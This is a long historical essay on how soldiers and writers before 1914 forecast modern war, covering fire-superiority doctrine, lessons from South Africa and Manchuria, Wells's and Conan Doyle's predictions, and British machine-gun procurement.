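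Open order protected men from bullets but took them out of their officers' reach. A soldier in a column had comrades at his elbow and a sergeant behind him, while a skirmisher lay behind a stone, five paces from the next man, and had to decide for himself to get up and run. Sir Ian Hamilton, a British general who had led attacks in South Africa, told Balck in a letter that the greatest danger in a charge was that the men would lie down, and that once down they would get up only to retreat.

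Morale was therefore a practical problem for every army that relied on conscripts. Balck, who put fire at the centre of his theory, also wrote that "tactics is psychology". The French colonel Charles Ardant du Picq, who died in the war of 1870, feared that soldiers would have to face death in greater isolation than ever before. He also saw the defender as always at a mental disadvantage, according to Jouko's summary of his posthumous book.

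French lecturers went further. In 1884–85 one taught at the staff college that a morally superior force could beat another twice its size. The idea appealed to France, which had fewer men than Germany. Another popular authority was the Russian general Mikhail Dragomirov, an admirer of the bayonet. In 1901 the newspaper *Le Petit Parisien* used his ideas to answer Bloch, arguing that more bullets did not necessarily mean more hits and calling people who wrote as Bloch did "tacticians of fear". The poor shooting in Bloch's own figures supports the point about hits, but it does not follow that courage would decide the battle.

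Cosson links the last change in French doctrine, the adoption of attack at all costs, to the problem of training conscripts. A 1905 law cut military service from three years to two and made it universal, so officers had less time to train a more varied intake. Methods that developed each soldier's initiative were available, but officers found them complicated and a threat to their authority. The new doctrine offered simple drills and tactics. Cosson argues that it was primarily a way of training soldiers, and that officers also hoped it would let them escape the trench warfare they had read about in reports from Manchuria. France restored the third year of service in 1913, too late to make much difference by August 1914.

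Historians call the wider belief in attacking the "cult of the offensive." *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) linked it to the outbreak of the war. *The 'Cult of the Offensive' Revisited* (2002) defends the soldiers on one point, arguing that they thought men had to become strong enough to use the new weapons, not that spirit alone could overcome firepower. This fits Balck well but not everyone. The British general Altham thought the assault "even of more importance than the attainment of fire mastery" that came before it (quoted in Roads to the Great War, 2020, from the historian Michael Howard).

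### What South Africa seemed to show

The Boer War was the theory's first serious test against magazine rifles. At Colenso, in December 1899, the British lost about 1,100 men and the Boers about forty. Judging by those losses alone, one might reasonably have given up on frontal attacks.

Balck instead blamed the way the British had fought. Their scouting was so poor that Boer fire at short range surprised whole units, some of them still in close order. They often attacked head-on without outnumbering the defenders. Their guns and infantry worked separately, and their generals held back too many troops. Only six of about sixteen battalions were seriously engaged at Colenso, and eleven battalions had not yet fought when the British gave up the hill of Spion Kop.

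These criticisms were accurate, but they made the theory very hard to refute. Under the regulations, an attack that had won fire superiority would succeed, so if an attack failed, an officer could always say it had not won enough. To test the claim, he would have needed to know in advance how many rifles, guns and shells would be enough against a given trench, and the theory did not include those numbers.

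Cosson writes that French officers argued over whether the Boer War was a minor colonial conflict or a warning about the next large war. Balck thought British soldiers came close to denying that attacks were feasible at all, and he was relieved when the Russo-Japanese War seemed to prove them wrong.

### What Manchuria seemed to show

The Russo-Japanese War began in February 1904, when Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur, a fortified harbour on the Chinese coast. Russia had trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, and Japan did nearly all the attacking. The table's figures come from Balck for the brigade attack in October and from HistoryNet for the others.

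| Japanese attack | Result | Japanese casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Nanshan hill, May 1904 | Nine charges failed, then one division got round by the shore and the Russians withdrew | Nearly 5,000 |
| Port Arthur, August 1904 | Six days of assaults took a few outlying forts | More than 18,000 |
| Heights near the Shaho river, October 1904 | One brigade took the position | 235 |
| 203 Metre Hill, Port Arthur, late 1904 | The Japanese took the hill, with heavy siege howitzers supporting them | About 8,000 in the final attack |
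| Mukden, February–March 1905 | The Russians retreated to escape encirclement | About 75,000 |

Bloch's readers could point to Port Arthur in August, where brave and well-trained infantry charged modern defences and achieved almost nothing. They could also point to Mukden, where Japan lost more than a quarter of its 270,000 men without destroying the Russian army. Cosson reports that French observers described battles that went on day and night for a week and decided nothing. He thinks their reports shook the army's confidence that a European war could be short and mobile. Other reports dealt in detail with machine guns.

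An officer who believed in the attack could cite the same battles, because the Japanese had taken Nanshan, Port Arthur and Mukden and won the war. HistoryNet describes a hypothetical European staff officer studying these battles carefully in 1910. He would probably conclude that victory went to the side that kept attacking and could bear the losses, and would resolve to be equally determined.

The attack in October was the best evidence for the theory, because the brigade did almost exactly what the regulations described. It advanced on a front of about two kilometres, with eight companies in the first line and three paces between the men. They halted once at 1,500 metres, then ran to 800, where they fired for two minutes. They advanced by rushes while the supporting troops joined the line, fired again from 250 metres, and took the position in a single run.

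But the Japanese victories did not show that infantry could break a well-defended front. At Nanshan and Mukden the Russians withdrew because the Japanese threatened to get round them. Russian infantry also relied on volley fire, which Balck thought inadequate against a well-hidden enemy, and their commanders seldom counter-attacked. Balck admitted that the "purely passive conduct of the Russians" had made the Japanese method easier. An attacker in Europe could not count on a passive enemy or an open flank.

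Balck also had evidence from ground without cover, but he gave it too little weight. The Japanese First Army fought in hills, where it could advance in long rushes. The Second and Fourth Armies fought on open plains, where their attacks often stopped within 400 metres of the Russians and the men had to dig. At Mukden one division took three days to get from 1,100 metres to assaulting distance. It built cover at eight successive positions, the last 125 metres from the enemy, and used sandbags for the closest ones. Balck nevertheless recommended the First Army's battles as the best lessons for German conditions. Much of the ground over which armies later attacked on the western front resembled the plains more than the hills.

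Observers of the Russo-Japanese War did agree on some things. In confidential instructions, the British concluded that thin lines could get to within 1,000 yards of the enemy with few losses, that attackers had to win fire superiority before they charged, and that they would need more ammunition. They also concluded that the bayonet still mattered. John Pershing, who watched the war for the US Army and later commanded American forces in France, thought the officer who ran ahead waving his hat was "in this new warfare a thing of the past", according to de Winter's *The consequences of World War Zero* (2020).

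### Manoeuvres without bullets

The evidence from abroad was mixed, and manoeuvres at home could do little to settle the question. Every European army held large manoeuvres each year, but Echevarria notes that these involved at most a few corps and no live fire. They could show whether a corps could march on time and find its way, and they could expose poor teamwork, as when German infantry and artillery struggled to coordinate their attacks in 1906 and 1907.

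Manoeuvres could not show whether fire superiority was possible. Nobody was being hit, so nobody's fire weakened, and an umpire had to decide who had won. Balck's one sure sign of fire superiority, men abandoning their trench under fire, could never appear.

Balck criticised the practice of choosing a "main firing position" 400 to 600 metres from the enemy, where the whole line would gather for the decisive exchange. This kept the attack orderly but ignored the hardest part, which was getting from there to the point where the charge began. Cosson finds the same weakness in the French manoeuvres, where infantry advanced with quick artillery support and little regard for the effect of the defenders' fire.

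A man who had fought for the Boers described one British charge in a German military journal. A line of 300 or 400 men stood up, fixed bayonets and charged, almost shoulder to shoulder and in places three or four deep. It reminded him of the charges at peacetime manoeuvres. The Boers kept firing, and the line broke up within 80 to 100 paces of them.

### August and September 1914

The French army attacked in Lorraine in mid-August 1914 and in the Ardennes, the wooded hills of southern Belgium, a week later. Both offensives failed. On 22 August, when French columns ran into German ones in the Ardennes fog, about 27,000 French soldiers died, more than on any other day in the country's history. By the end of the month about 75,000 were dead, and the total of killed, wounded and missing was well over 200,000. The army suffered about as many casualties again in September, which included the battle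 of the Marne. The Strategy Bridge's *A Cult of Lethality?* (2018) gives nearly a million French casualties for the opening offensives, but that is closer to the total for all of 1914.

General Joseph Joffre, the French commander, wrote to the war minister on 24 August that his corps had not shown the offensive qualities he expected, although they outnumbered the enemy. Theatrum Belli disputes the numbers and blames the plan Joffre and his staff had made. Joffre's headquarters gave a more useful explanation the same day, when it reminded the armies that artillery must prepare every attack and that infantry should not charge from too far away. *Nelson's history of the war*, published during the fighting, agreed that all the Allies had to some extent neglected this rule, although their textbooks taught it.

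The German attacks of August went much better. Weapons and Warfare's *Strategy and Tactics* credits the victory in the Ardennes to the ordinary divisions of the German Fourth Army, whose regulations called for both attacking and winning fire superiority. The Germans had another advantage there because both sides were on the move when they met. Balck had observed in 1908 that only the German army fully embraced such encounters in its regulations, while other armies treated them with caution. The side that deployed and attacked first usually won.

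German infantry had less success against defenders who were ready for them. At Liège, on the night of 5 August, several brigades tried to push between the Belgian forts before the heaviest guns had arrived, but only one got through to the city. In early September, repeated German attacks on the prepared French positions around Nancy also failed. These attacks had already shown the limits of the staffs' assumptions, although Echevarria is right that, across the campaign as a whole, they seemed to hold for the first eight weeks on the western front.

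In mid-September, at the end of the Marne campaign, the retreating Germans dug in on the heights north of the river Aisne, and French and British troops attacked them there. The Allies now knew that they needed artillery preparation, but they had too few heavy guns and could not find the German batteries behind the ridge. The attacks stalled within days. The French failures in August can be put down to infantry advancing without enough fire, but on the Aisne the armies tried to gain the superior fire their regulations called for and could not.

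| Part | The staffs' claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Modern fire will sweep 800 metres or more, and close formations will not survive there | It did, and they did not | Right |
| Quantity | More rifles than the defender, with field guns in support, can win fire superiority | Often enough against troops in the open, seldom against trenches | Wrong for trenches |
| Effect on battle | An attack that has won fire superiority will take the position, at a heavy price | It usually took the front trench | Right |
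| Effect on battle | Conscripts will go forward under heavy losses | They did in every army, though many French units refused in 1917 | Right |
| Effect on battle | Spirit can make up for weaker numbers or weaker fire | French attacks in August 1914 failed despite it | Wrong |
| Effect on the war | Successful attacks will bring a quick decision | The western front hardly moved for more than three years | Wrong |

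The staffs identified the problem correctly, and their solution was part of the one armies used in 1918. It was insufficient partly because trenches required far more fire than the staffs had planned for. According to Echevarria, the staffs also wrongly assumed that fire superiority would be enough to prevent a stalemate. Because they spent their money and effort on firepower, they had developed little that could carry an attack through a second and third line before the defender's reserves arrived.

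## The writers' forecast: new machines would decide wars

Bloch and the staffs argued about weapons that armies already owned. A third group, mostly novelists and journalists, predicted that machines not yet built would decide wars and make existing armies useless. Some meant this as a serious forecast, others as a warning or a joke.

The English novelist H. G. Wells made the most serious attempt. In 1901 he wrote a series of magazine articles about the new century, which soon became the book *Anticipations* (Wells, 1902). In it he complained that a story has to settle on one outcome and cannot show the alternatives. He also distrusted forecasts that extended a present trend. London had grown sevenfold in a hundred years, and he admitted that he had once assumed it would keep growing at that rate. He now thought a forecaster should work out what had caused the growth and ask whether those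 causes would last.

### Riflemen, engineers and a blind enemy

Wells's chapter on war starts with an idealised war between two fully prepared states. He thought the rifle was becoming a weapon for experts. With a telescopic sight it would be accurate at a mile or more, and it would fire either single shots or a spray of bullets, much like the light machine guns that armies issued during the First World War. Two hidden marksmen could then stop a far larger force, a few hundred could hold a very long position, and a few thousand might hold a frontier.

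Wells expected that attackers could approach these defenders only at night or behind smoke shells, digging pits as they went. If they took a position in the dark, the defenders would set up again further back by dawn. Bloch had told Stead that smoke was gone from the battlefield for ever, so Wells's forecast was more accurate on that point.

H. G. Wells expected the fighting to spread along the whole frontier and continue without a decisive battle. The commander would sit at a telephone far to the rear, sending help wherever the line weakened. Machines would dig second, third and fourth lines of trenches behind the first. Observers in balloons would direct long-range guns, and men within eight miles of the front on either side would live with the risk of a sudden shell. The rest of the population would work for the war, and he thought this would force something like socialism on any state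 that wanted to win.

Wells wrote that war was entering "the field of the exact sciences" and that officers would have to be engineers. The country with the most educated engineers, doctors and teachers would win. He had no hope for the British army of 1901, which he pictured as a kindly old general on horseback leading half-trained boys to be shot by men they could not see. He also made the ugly claim that part of the winning nation's strength would be its readiness to educate, sterilise, export or poison the people its economy had no use for.

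Aircraft would break the deadlock. Each side would send up armed airships to destroy the other's balloons, mostly by ramming them with steel prows. The winner could then see everything, hide his own movements and bomb the roads and camps behind the enemy's trenches, until the line gave way and a general advance began. The invader would finish the war by seizing waterworks, power stations and food routes. (Wells returned to air war in a novel of 1908, *The War in the Air*, and to armoured vehicles in a story of 1903, "The Land Ironclads".)

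But Wells wrote that real war would "never be that theoretical deadlock we have sketched", because one side would always be better prepared and would attack only when it knew it would win. The deadlock he presented as a limiting case was a very good description of the western front, but he predicted swift, one-sided wars, and anyone who acted on the whole chapter in 1902 would have prepared for those.

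| Wells's claim | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal, well-prepared armies will face each other from successive lines of trenches | They did in the west from the autumn of 1914 | Right |
| Real opponents will be too unequal for this to happen | The western front hardly moved for more than three years | Wrong |
| A few thousand experts can hold a frontier, and mass infantry is useless | Millions of men held the western front, most of them conscripts or wartime recruits | Wrong |
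| Observers in the air will direct guns on to distant targets | This became routine | Right |
| The side that commands the air will break the enemy's line | Command of the air helped armies attack but did not break a front by itself | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| The whole economy will go to war under state direction | Governments took control of railways, munitions and food | Right |
| Ships that raid commerce will have a short run | True of most of Germany's cruisers overseas, false of its submarines | Right for surface ships, wrong for submarines |
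| Landings from the sea will be easier than ever | At Gallipoli in 1915 Turkish troops penned the Allied landing force close to the beaches | Wrong |

Wells had read Bloch and disagreed with him in a footnote. Bloch thought a war between Russia and Austria-Hungary would open with large numbers of Russian cavalry. Wells replied that small parties of riflemen on bicycles would stop them, and that deadlock was more likely even on such a long frontier. In the First World War the eastern front moved a good deal, though cavalry was not the main reason.

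### "Very probably before 1950"

Wells wrote that "long before the year A.D. 2000, and very probably before 1950," an aeroplane would have flown and landed safely. Later accounts often say he predicted that the aeroplane would arrive in about 1950, but he gave that year as a latest date. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, so the forecast was right.

Wells's forecast passes because he gave 1950 as the latest date for a first flight. If he had predicted a first flight in 1950 itself, he would have been looking 49 years ahead, and the 30 per cent rule that Fye and colleagues used would accept a date between about 1935 and 1965. He would have missed that range by more than thirty years. His actual forecast would still have been little help to a general deciding when to buy aircraft.

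Wells added to the confusion by later describing his forecast of air combat as more definite than it was. *What is Coming?* (Wells, 1916), a wartime book of forecasts, says that he had doubted whether air fighting would be possible before 1950, and counts this as a miss. *Anticipations* says that armies would use the aeroplane as soon as it worked, but sets its imagined air battle above "the deadlocked marksmen of 1950". A reader could fairly take 1950 as his date for air combat, which began in the first months of the First World War.

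### Submarines

Wells's worst forecast was about submarines. He could not imagine one "doing anything but suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He predicted that the crew would suffer headaches and nausea, see almost nothing, and hit a ship with a torpedo about as often as a blindfolded man would hit a charging elephant with a revolver. He thought submarines would at most help whichever navy was already winning, in harbours and narrow waters. He was right that life on board was wretched and dangerous, but on 22 September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in little more than an hour.

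Arthur Conan Doyle took the opposite view in *Danger!*, a story in the *Strand Magazine* for July 1914. A small country called Norland goes to war with Britain, and Captain John Sirius takes eight submarines to sea to sink ships carrying food. Bread becomes too expensive to buy, and Britain has to make peace. Sirius marvels that the British spent nearly a hundred million pounds a year on forces that proved "of no use whatever" (quoted in Johnson 2014).

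The magazine printed replies from naval officers and other experts with the story. Admiral Sir Compton Domvile thought the story improbable and compared it to Jules Verne. Admiral Penrose Fitzgerald did not believe that any civilised nation would torpedo unarmed merchant ships. His objection was about how governments would behave, not what submarines could do. He was right for a while, but Germany began attacking merchant ships without warning in February 1915. It limited these attacks after American protests, then dropped the limits in February 1917.

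The Arthur Conan Doyle Encyclopedia's *Danger! Conan Doyle and the Submarine* argues that the danger in the story very nearly became real in 1917. Submarines sank more than 800,000 tons of shipping that April, which badly frightened the British government. But Germany had more than a hundred submarines by then, against Sirius's eight, and Britain kept itself fed by sailing its ships in escorted convoys. The attacks also helped bring the United States into the war, whereas no neutral power reacts this way in the story. Conan Doyle was right about the weapon and the target, but badly wrong about how many submarines it would take and how the war would end.

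Conan Doyle (1914) claimed success early, writing in a letter to the *Daily Mail* of 29 October 1914 that events had shown how far his warning was justified (*Sir Arthur Conan Doyle about Danger!*). His story was about merchant ships, but German submarines had by then sunk several warships and only one British merchant ship, nine days earlier.

Earlier stories had used both parts of Conan Doyle's idea, submarine attacks and a Britain cut off from its food. Wintjes (2023), in *‘They got it all wrong!’*, a study of Victorian war fiction, describes Charles Gleig's *When All Men Starve* (1898), in which the navy fails to protect Britain's shipping and hungry crowds riot in London. In George Griffith's "The Raid of Le Vengeur" (1901), a French submarine attacks British ships off the south coast until a destroyer hunts it down. By 1914 every large navy had submarines, and Conan Doyle added the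 idea of using them against the food supply.

### Robida's poison gas

The French illustrator Albert Robida drew more of the weapons of 1914–18 than anyone else, and drew them earlier. He filled an October 1883 issue of his magazine *La Caricature* with an imagined war of the twentieth century, and published a revised version as an album in 1887. According to *Future-War Fiction* (Clarke, 1997), Robida's war included armoured fighting vehicles, bombers, fighter aircraft, flame-throwers, germ weapons, underwater troops and poison gas released by a Medical Assault Corps.

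Robida was joking. The story is set in 1945, and its hero, Fabius Molinas of Toulouse, rises quickly from air gunner to commander of a submarine called the *Potassium Cyanide*. In one scene aircraft drop gas on a town and kill everyone in it, which the narrator describes as one of the accidents of war to which science has accustomed people. Robida did not try to work out what such weapons would do to armies or governments, so his drawings can get credit only for predicting what the weapons could do.

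According to Lacaze, a French publisher reissued Robida's 1883 pictures in 1916 as the work of a prophet, with a subtitle saying they showed the war as it really was, foreseen thirty-three years earlier. In *Albert Robida's Imperfect Future*, Hendrick goes further and calls him the man who most accurately predicted the modern world before 1914. That judgment depends on which pictures one considers, since Robida also imagined a twentieth century with transatlantic balloons, undersea cities and blocks of flats made of compressed paper.

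### Four hundred wars

Wells, Conan Doyle and Robida are the best remembered of the many writers who told stories of a coming war. Clarke, the historian who did most to catalogue these stories, estimates that writers in English, French and German produced at least 400 of them between 1871 and 1914. In *The Shape of Wars to Come*, he counts at least a dozen versions of the Great War from 1900 and 1901 alone.

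About two-thirds of the stories kept close to known military and political facts. Many argued for a larger army or more ships, and newspapers found that the stories sold copies. The enemy changed with the news, so British writers mostly feared France until the turn of the century and Germany afterwards. The most productive author was Émile Driant, a French officer who wrote as Capitaine Danrit and was killed at Verdun in 1916. Seven of his works total more than 7,500 pages, in which France beats Germany and, separately, Britain.

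Clarke finds that this fiction encouraged readers to expect a short war with conventional weapons, modest casualties and reasonably decent conduct. His best example is *The Great War of 189–*, which the British admiral Philip Colomb and several other experts wrote for an illustrated magazine in the early 1890s. It opens with an attempt to assassinate a prince in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary moves against Serbia, Russia responds, and the alliances pull in Germany, France and eventually Britain. These events closely resemble those of summer 1914. But the war that follows consists of rapid marches, cavalry charges and one-day battles, and it is over by Christmas.

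Professional soldiers had the same expectations. In *Forecasts of Warfare in Fiction 1803–1914* (1967), Clarke quotes Lord French, who commanded the British army in France in 1914, as saying that neither experience nor study had led him to anticipate a war of positions.

Wintjes thinks this verdict on the novelists is too harsh. His strongest case is Louis Tracy's *The Final War* (1896), in which more than 200,000 German soldiers attack on a narrow front near Stralsund after a long bombardment. Haze covers their approach, but machine guns and rifles bring down 15,000 of them in about half an hour. By evening they have lost nearly 50,000 men for no gain, compared with the roughly 57,000 the British army lost on the first day of the Somme. In a William Le Queux novel of 1894, the British lose 20,000 of their 50,000 men in a single day's battle for Birmingham.

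These scenes are good evidence that readers had met the idea of mass slaughter before 1914. They are weaker evidence that writers foresaw the war as a whole. Tracy's story ends in lasting world peace, after a cavalry raid has captured the German emperor and British troops have fought with electric rifles powered by batteries on their backs. Wintjes mostly considers how violent the battles were, while Clarke considers how long the war lasted and what kind of war it was, so both can be right. Wintjes also works from examples and does not count how many stories contain a scene like the one at Stralsund.

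With so many stories published, some were likely to be right by luck. If each of 400 stories had only a one in a hundred chance of describing a particular feature of the coming war by luck, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 98 per cent. Since the writers copied one another, the 400 stories amounted to fewer than 400 separate guesses, but even 100 separate guesses would give a 63 per cent chance. A minister reading this fiction in 1913 had no way to tell that he should worry about the submarine story and not, for example, Jules Lermina's tale of a scientist who blows up Mont Blanc to destroy an Asian army.

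Luck is a less convincing explanation for Wells's forecast of deadlock, because too many of its details fit together: trenches in depth, telephones, artillery directed by observers, and an economy under state control. But Wells did not reach the idea independently, since Bloch had already argued that there would be a deadlock.

### Wells marks his own work

Wells reviewed his forecasts in 1916, during the war. He counted his prediction of trench deadlock among his luckiest shots, and also cited his choice of Belgium as a battleground and his doubts about Russian power. He conceded that most of his dates were too early, such as his expectation of a special motor road from London to Brighton before 1910. He drew "a modest veil" over the worse misses and said he preferred to count the hits. In The Spectator's *What is Coming?* (1916), the reviewer asked whether Wells was pointing out his successes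 or rubbing them in.

His list has two serious faults. It leaves out his statement that the deadlock would never occur in practice, and it counts his view of submarines as a success. That view was a little easier to believe in early 1916, while Germany was holding its submarines back, but a submarine had already sunk the three cruisers.

Wells was more generous about Bloch, whom he called the prophet who had emerged from the war "with the most honour". He called himself Bloch's humble disciple and admitted that he had not realised how carefully the Germans had studied Bloch's book. Wells had foreseen the trenches, but when the war broke out he predicted a short one. He had wrongly judged Germany's leadership by its theatrical Kaiser, and so expected the German army to wreck itself against the Allied line in massed attacks and cavalry charges.

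Wells also defended Bloch too readily. He attributed the Germans' success in driving the Russians out of Poland in 1915 to a Russian shortage of munitions, and dismissed their conquest of Serbia as no real part of the war. Balck had similarly protected his faith in the attack by blaming the British defeats in South Africa on British mistakes.

In December 1915 Wells also made a new forecast, that the war would end in exhaustion and a negotiation between armies that could hardly move, and that nobody would march in triumph into an enemy capital. Exhaustion did a great deal to end the war, and no Allied army fought its way to Berlin. But the western front had been moving for more than six months by the time the Germans asked for an armistice.

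## Machine guns: a known weapon bought in small numbers

Wells and Conan Doyle wrote about machines that did not yet exist or had barely been used in war, but every major army already knew the machine gun. Officers could still underestimate what one gun would do, plan to use it badly, or buy too few.

### What observers saw in Manchuria

Foreign officers who observed the Russo-Japanese War stressed the power of machine guns. General Hamilton described a trench at Shen-tan-pu where the Japanese beat off five Russian attacks with the help of a single machine gun. He had heard, but not verified, that a thousand Russians lay dead in front of it. Another British officer, Haldane, wrote that the Japanese suffered severely wherever the Russian line had machine guns. At Mukden four Russian machine guns held up an attack until the Japanese dragged two mountain guns to within 500 yards, hid them behind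 a wall and fired through holes in it, destroying two of the machine guns.

The reports also covered tactics. In January 1905 four Russian machine guns opened fire at about 1,100 yards on a Japanese line in open order and hardly slowed it. In March two Russian guns did not fire until the Japanese were 200 or 300 yards away, then stopped the assault and inflicted heavy losses. The Japanese also used machine guns in attack. At Mukden on 1 March, all of one division's guns, between 12 and 18, fired on a single Russian strongpoint, and the infantry advanced whenever the Russians stopped shooting.

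General Kuropatkin, who commanded the Russian land forces, complained that he never had enough machine guns. He ordered 657 Maxims in 1904 and received 62, according to *Lessons Learned From the Use of the Machine Gun* (Kenda, 2005). He later recommended a gun for every company. The Russian army did learn from the experience. It had 64 machine guns on the eve of the war and 118 companies of eight guns each by the end of 1906.

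Readers of the popular accounts might have missed all this. Kenny (2017), in *The Development of Machine Gun Doctrine During the First World War*, notes that Hamilton's bestselling memoir of the campaign never mentions machine guns, although his official report does. The French general de Négrier also left them out of his book on the war's lessons. Japan's victory also weakened the warning.

### Applin's manual

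Applin, a British cavalry captain who had taught shooting in South Africa and Malta, gathered these reports into a handbook, *Machine-Gun Tactics* (1910). He first compared the gun with riflemen. In a 1904 test, 42 trained riflemen and one Maxim each had a minute to fire at a line of dummy infantry 1,000 yards away. The riflemen fired 408 rounds and scored 62 hits, and the Maxim fired 228 and scored 69. On hits alone, the gun was worth about 47 of these men. Applin put it at 50 rifles or more, the same figure the Russians used. The riflemen would probably have done worse against the Maxim in battle, because they would have been under fire, while the gun's mounting held it steady whatever the gunner felt.

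Much of Applin's teaching depended on the gun's narrow spread of fire. At 1,000 yards, three-quarters of its bullets fell in a strip 70 yards deep and 8 feet wide. At 1,500 yards the strip was only 60 yards deep, so a gunner who misjudged the distance by more than 30 yards would miss. Applin proposed setting six guns at ranges 25 yards apart, so that their strips overlapped and covered a depth of 185 yards. This required several guns under one officer, and crews who had trained only in pairs could not do it at short notice, so he wanted each brigade to combine its battalions' guns into batteries in peacetime.

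The narrow spread also made it safe to shoot over the heads of friendly infantry. Applin allowed this on level ground at 800 yards or more, provided the infantry were at least 200 yards from the target. He also recommended indirect fire from behind a hill. He reprinted the results of an American trial in which a gun fired at fifteen kneeling figures 1,000 yards away, hidden from the gunner by a canvas screen. The first 30 rounds hit nine figures, and the next 30 hit twelve.

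Applin wanted attacking machine guns to cover the advance, fire rapidly on the point of assault, and then move quickly into the captured trench to meet the counter-attack. In defence, he wanted each gun to have at least two hidden positions, with more prepared behind them, and to cross its fire with its neighbour's. Armies used all of these methods on the western front.

He did not foresee the front itself. His guns travelled on pack horses with mounted crews, and he devoted long passages to cavalry, rear guards and ambushes. He wanted most guns in a defended position kept in reserve. He left out the Rexar, a 17½-pound weapon fired from the shoulder, because he considered it closer to an automatic rifle. Light guns that infantry could carry forward became the most common automatic weapons of the later war. He also based his plans on the two guns per battalion that the army already had.

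Colonel Congreve, who chaired the lecture from which the book grew, noticed that Applin had also said little about how to attack an enemy's machine guns, which for most officers mattered more than handling their own. In the book Applin mostly leaves this to the artillery.

Applin later reported that an unnamed general who reviewed the book for the War Office said it was before its time and should be put away for ten years. The US Army bought most of the first edition as a textbook.

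### Two guns a battalion

The three main armies on the western front went to war with the same proportion of machine guns to infantry.

| Army | Guns in 1914 | Who controlled them |
|---|---|---|
| British | 2 per battalion, 8 per brigade of four battalions | A junior officer in each battalion |
| French | 2 per battalion, 6 per regiment of three battalions | A section with each battalion |
| German | 6 per regiment of three battalions | One company under the regimental commander |

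The Germans also had extra guns outside this scheme, including six for each light infantry battalion. Russia, which had the most experience of fighting with machine guns, gave eight to each regiment of four battalions, again two per battalion.

The German advantage was in organisation. A German regimental commander could put six guns under one captain on the most important ground, while a British brigadier had eight guns in four separate pairs that had seldom trained together. This helps explain why Allied soldiers often greatly overestimated how many machine guns the Germans had.

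In 1910 General Smith-Dorrien's spokesman told a British staff conference that chances to use the machine gun were brief and local, and that guns grouped at brigade level would miss them. This was a fair objection in a war of movement, but it was much weaker in trenches, where the guns could stay in place and the crews could measure every distance beforehand.

### Why so few

In 1909 the School of Musketry asked for six machine guns a battalion. According to the British official historian, Sir James Edmonds, the army refused for financial reasons and trained its men to shoot faster instead. The historian Dominick Graham, whose account Kenny follows, disputes this. Sir Richard Acland, a finance official at the War Office, had offered the chief of the general staff more machine guns, and the general had turned them down. Money was certainly tight, as most defence spending went to the navy and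 the army re-equipped its artillery before its infantry. But that cannot explain why the general refused guns that the finance branch was offering.

Weight was a better reason for keeping the guns out of an attack. A Russian Maxim of 1905 weighed 107 pounds on its tripod and 537 on its wheeled carriage. At Modder River, in South Africa, the Scots Guards took their machine gun forward with the leading infantry, and a Boer automatic cannon knocked it out in less than five minutes. Weight mattered much less to men defending a trench, so it does not explain why the armies had so few machine guns for defence.

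The guns had also earned a reputation in South Africa for jamming. Applin blamed the crews, and the Japanese record supports him. Japanese gunners had trouble after 1,800 rounds in October 1904, but the following March one section fired 11,000 without a fault. British gunners had little chance to become as skilled, because the army allowed each gun 3,500 practice rounds a year, or 14 minutes of firing at 250 rounds a minute. Some designs were also poor. Rawling's *Technology in Search of a Role* describes the Colts that a Canadian battalion took into action at Ypres in April 1915. One jammed and needed a new barrel in the face of the enemy, one stopped after a few rounds, one was never used, and the crew abandoned the last because it was too heavy to carry away.

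Rawling also gives weight to colonial associations. Machine guns had killed Zulus and Sudanese in large numbers, and many officers assumed that white troops would stand up to them better. This attitude explains little about the numbers bought, because Britain had much more colonial experience with the weapon than Germany did, yet both settled on two guns a battalion. After 1905 officers also had evidence from a war between two modern armies.

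There is plenty of evidence that regimental habit kept machine gun numbers low, though much of it is anecdotal. Edward Spears, a young cavalry officer, told his brigadier during an exercise that his machine guns had wiped out the brigade. The brigadier accused him of lacking cavalry spirit and made him walk back to barracks. J. F. C. Fuller thought tradition was the whole explanation, since a British battalion had two guns in 1899 and still had two in 1914.

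A simple calculation probably did more than any of these to keep the number of guns down. If one gun was worth 50 rifles, two guns added only a tenth to the firepower of a battalion of a thousand men, and four more would have added another fifth. Major N. R. McMahon, chief instructor at the School of Musketry, led the campaign for more guns. When he lost, he tried to get the same volume of fire from rifles, through the rapid-fire training that British regulars received before the war.

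The calculation was reasonable, but it assumed the army would keep its trained riflemen. By the end of 1914 the British army had more than 95,000 men killed, wounded or missing, many of them regulars with this training. Replacing them with equally skilled soldiers took years, and factories could make guns much faster. McMahon, who was killed in November 1914, had wanted automatic weapons partly because he expected a large war to bring in half-trained men who could not shoot well enough to win fire superiority.

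His opponents in the general staff placed less weight on fire than he did. "Victory is won actually by the bayonet, or by the fear of it," Brigadier General Kiggell told the staff conference of 1910, and he thought Manchuria had proved it. The refusal of light machine guns followed from this view.

### "Much over-rated"

The best-known evidence that British generals despised the machine gun is a remark attributed to Sir Douglas Haig, who commanded the First Army in 1915 and later all British forces in France. He supposedly called it "a much over-rated weapon" and said that two per battalion were more than sufficient.

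The words come from a memoir by C. D. Baker-Carr, who founded the army's machine-gun school in France. He wrote that he had asked for four guns per battalion instead of two, and that "one army commander", whom he did not name, had given this reply. Basil Liddell Hart named Haig in his 1930 history of the war. When a journalist challenged him four years later, Liddell Hart said that Baker-Carr had told him privately that it was Haig, and that the remark came from a minute in his files.

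In the papers of George Lindsay, Baker-Carr's colleague at the school, Kenny found generals' replies from April 1915 on whether to form machine-gun companies for each brigade. Haig opposed the idea unless more guns became available, because it would take guns away from the battalions. He wrote that "at least four machine guns are required with each battalion", the number Baker-Carr says he was asking for. Smith-Dorrien, commanding the Second Army, replied that "we cannot have too many of them". Britain had only two armies in France that month, so Haig and Smith-Dorrien are the only army commanders who could have made the famous remark, and neither wrote anything like it in these replies. The one discouraging reply came from a staff colonel, who doubted that there was time to train the companies.

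Baker-Carr may have been thinking of some other exchange. But he published his recollection fifteen years later, Haig had opposed his plan, and he gave the name only in private. Haig's letter is much better evidence. People have nevertheless added details to the remark over time. In a Great War Forum thread begun by Desmond7 (2004), another member quotes it, without a reference, as Haig's minute to the War Council of 14 April 1915.

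### From eleven a year to twelve a week

Between 1904 and 1914 the manufacturer Vickers delivered about 11 machine guns a year to the British army. In the first months of the war it delivered about 12 a week. A British division of twelve battalions had 24 guns, and doubling that number would have taken Vickers more than two years at the peacetime rate, compared with two weeks at the new rate. This was still far too slow for an army that was adding dozens of divisions, and the Canadians had to take Colts because Britain had no Vickers guns to spare.

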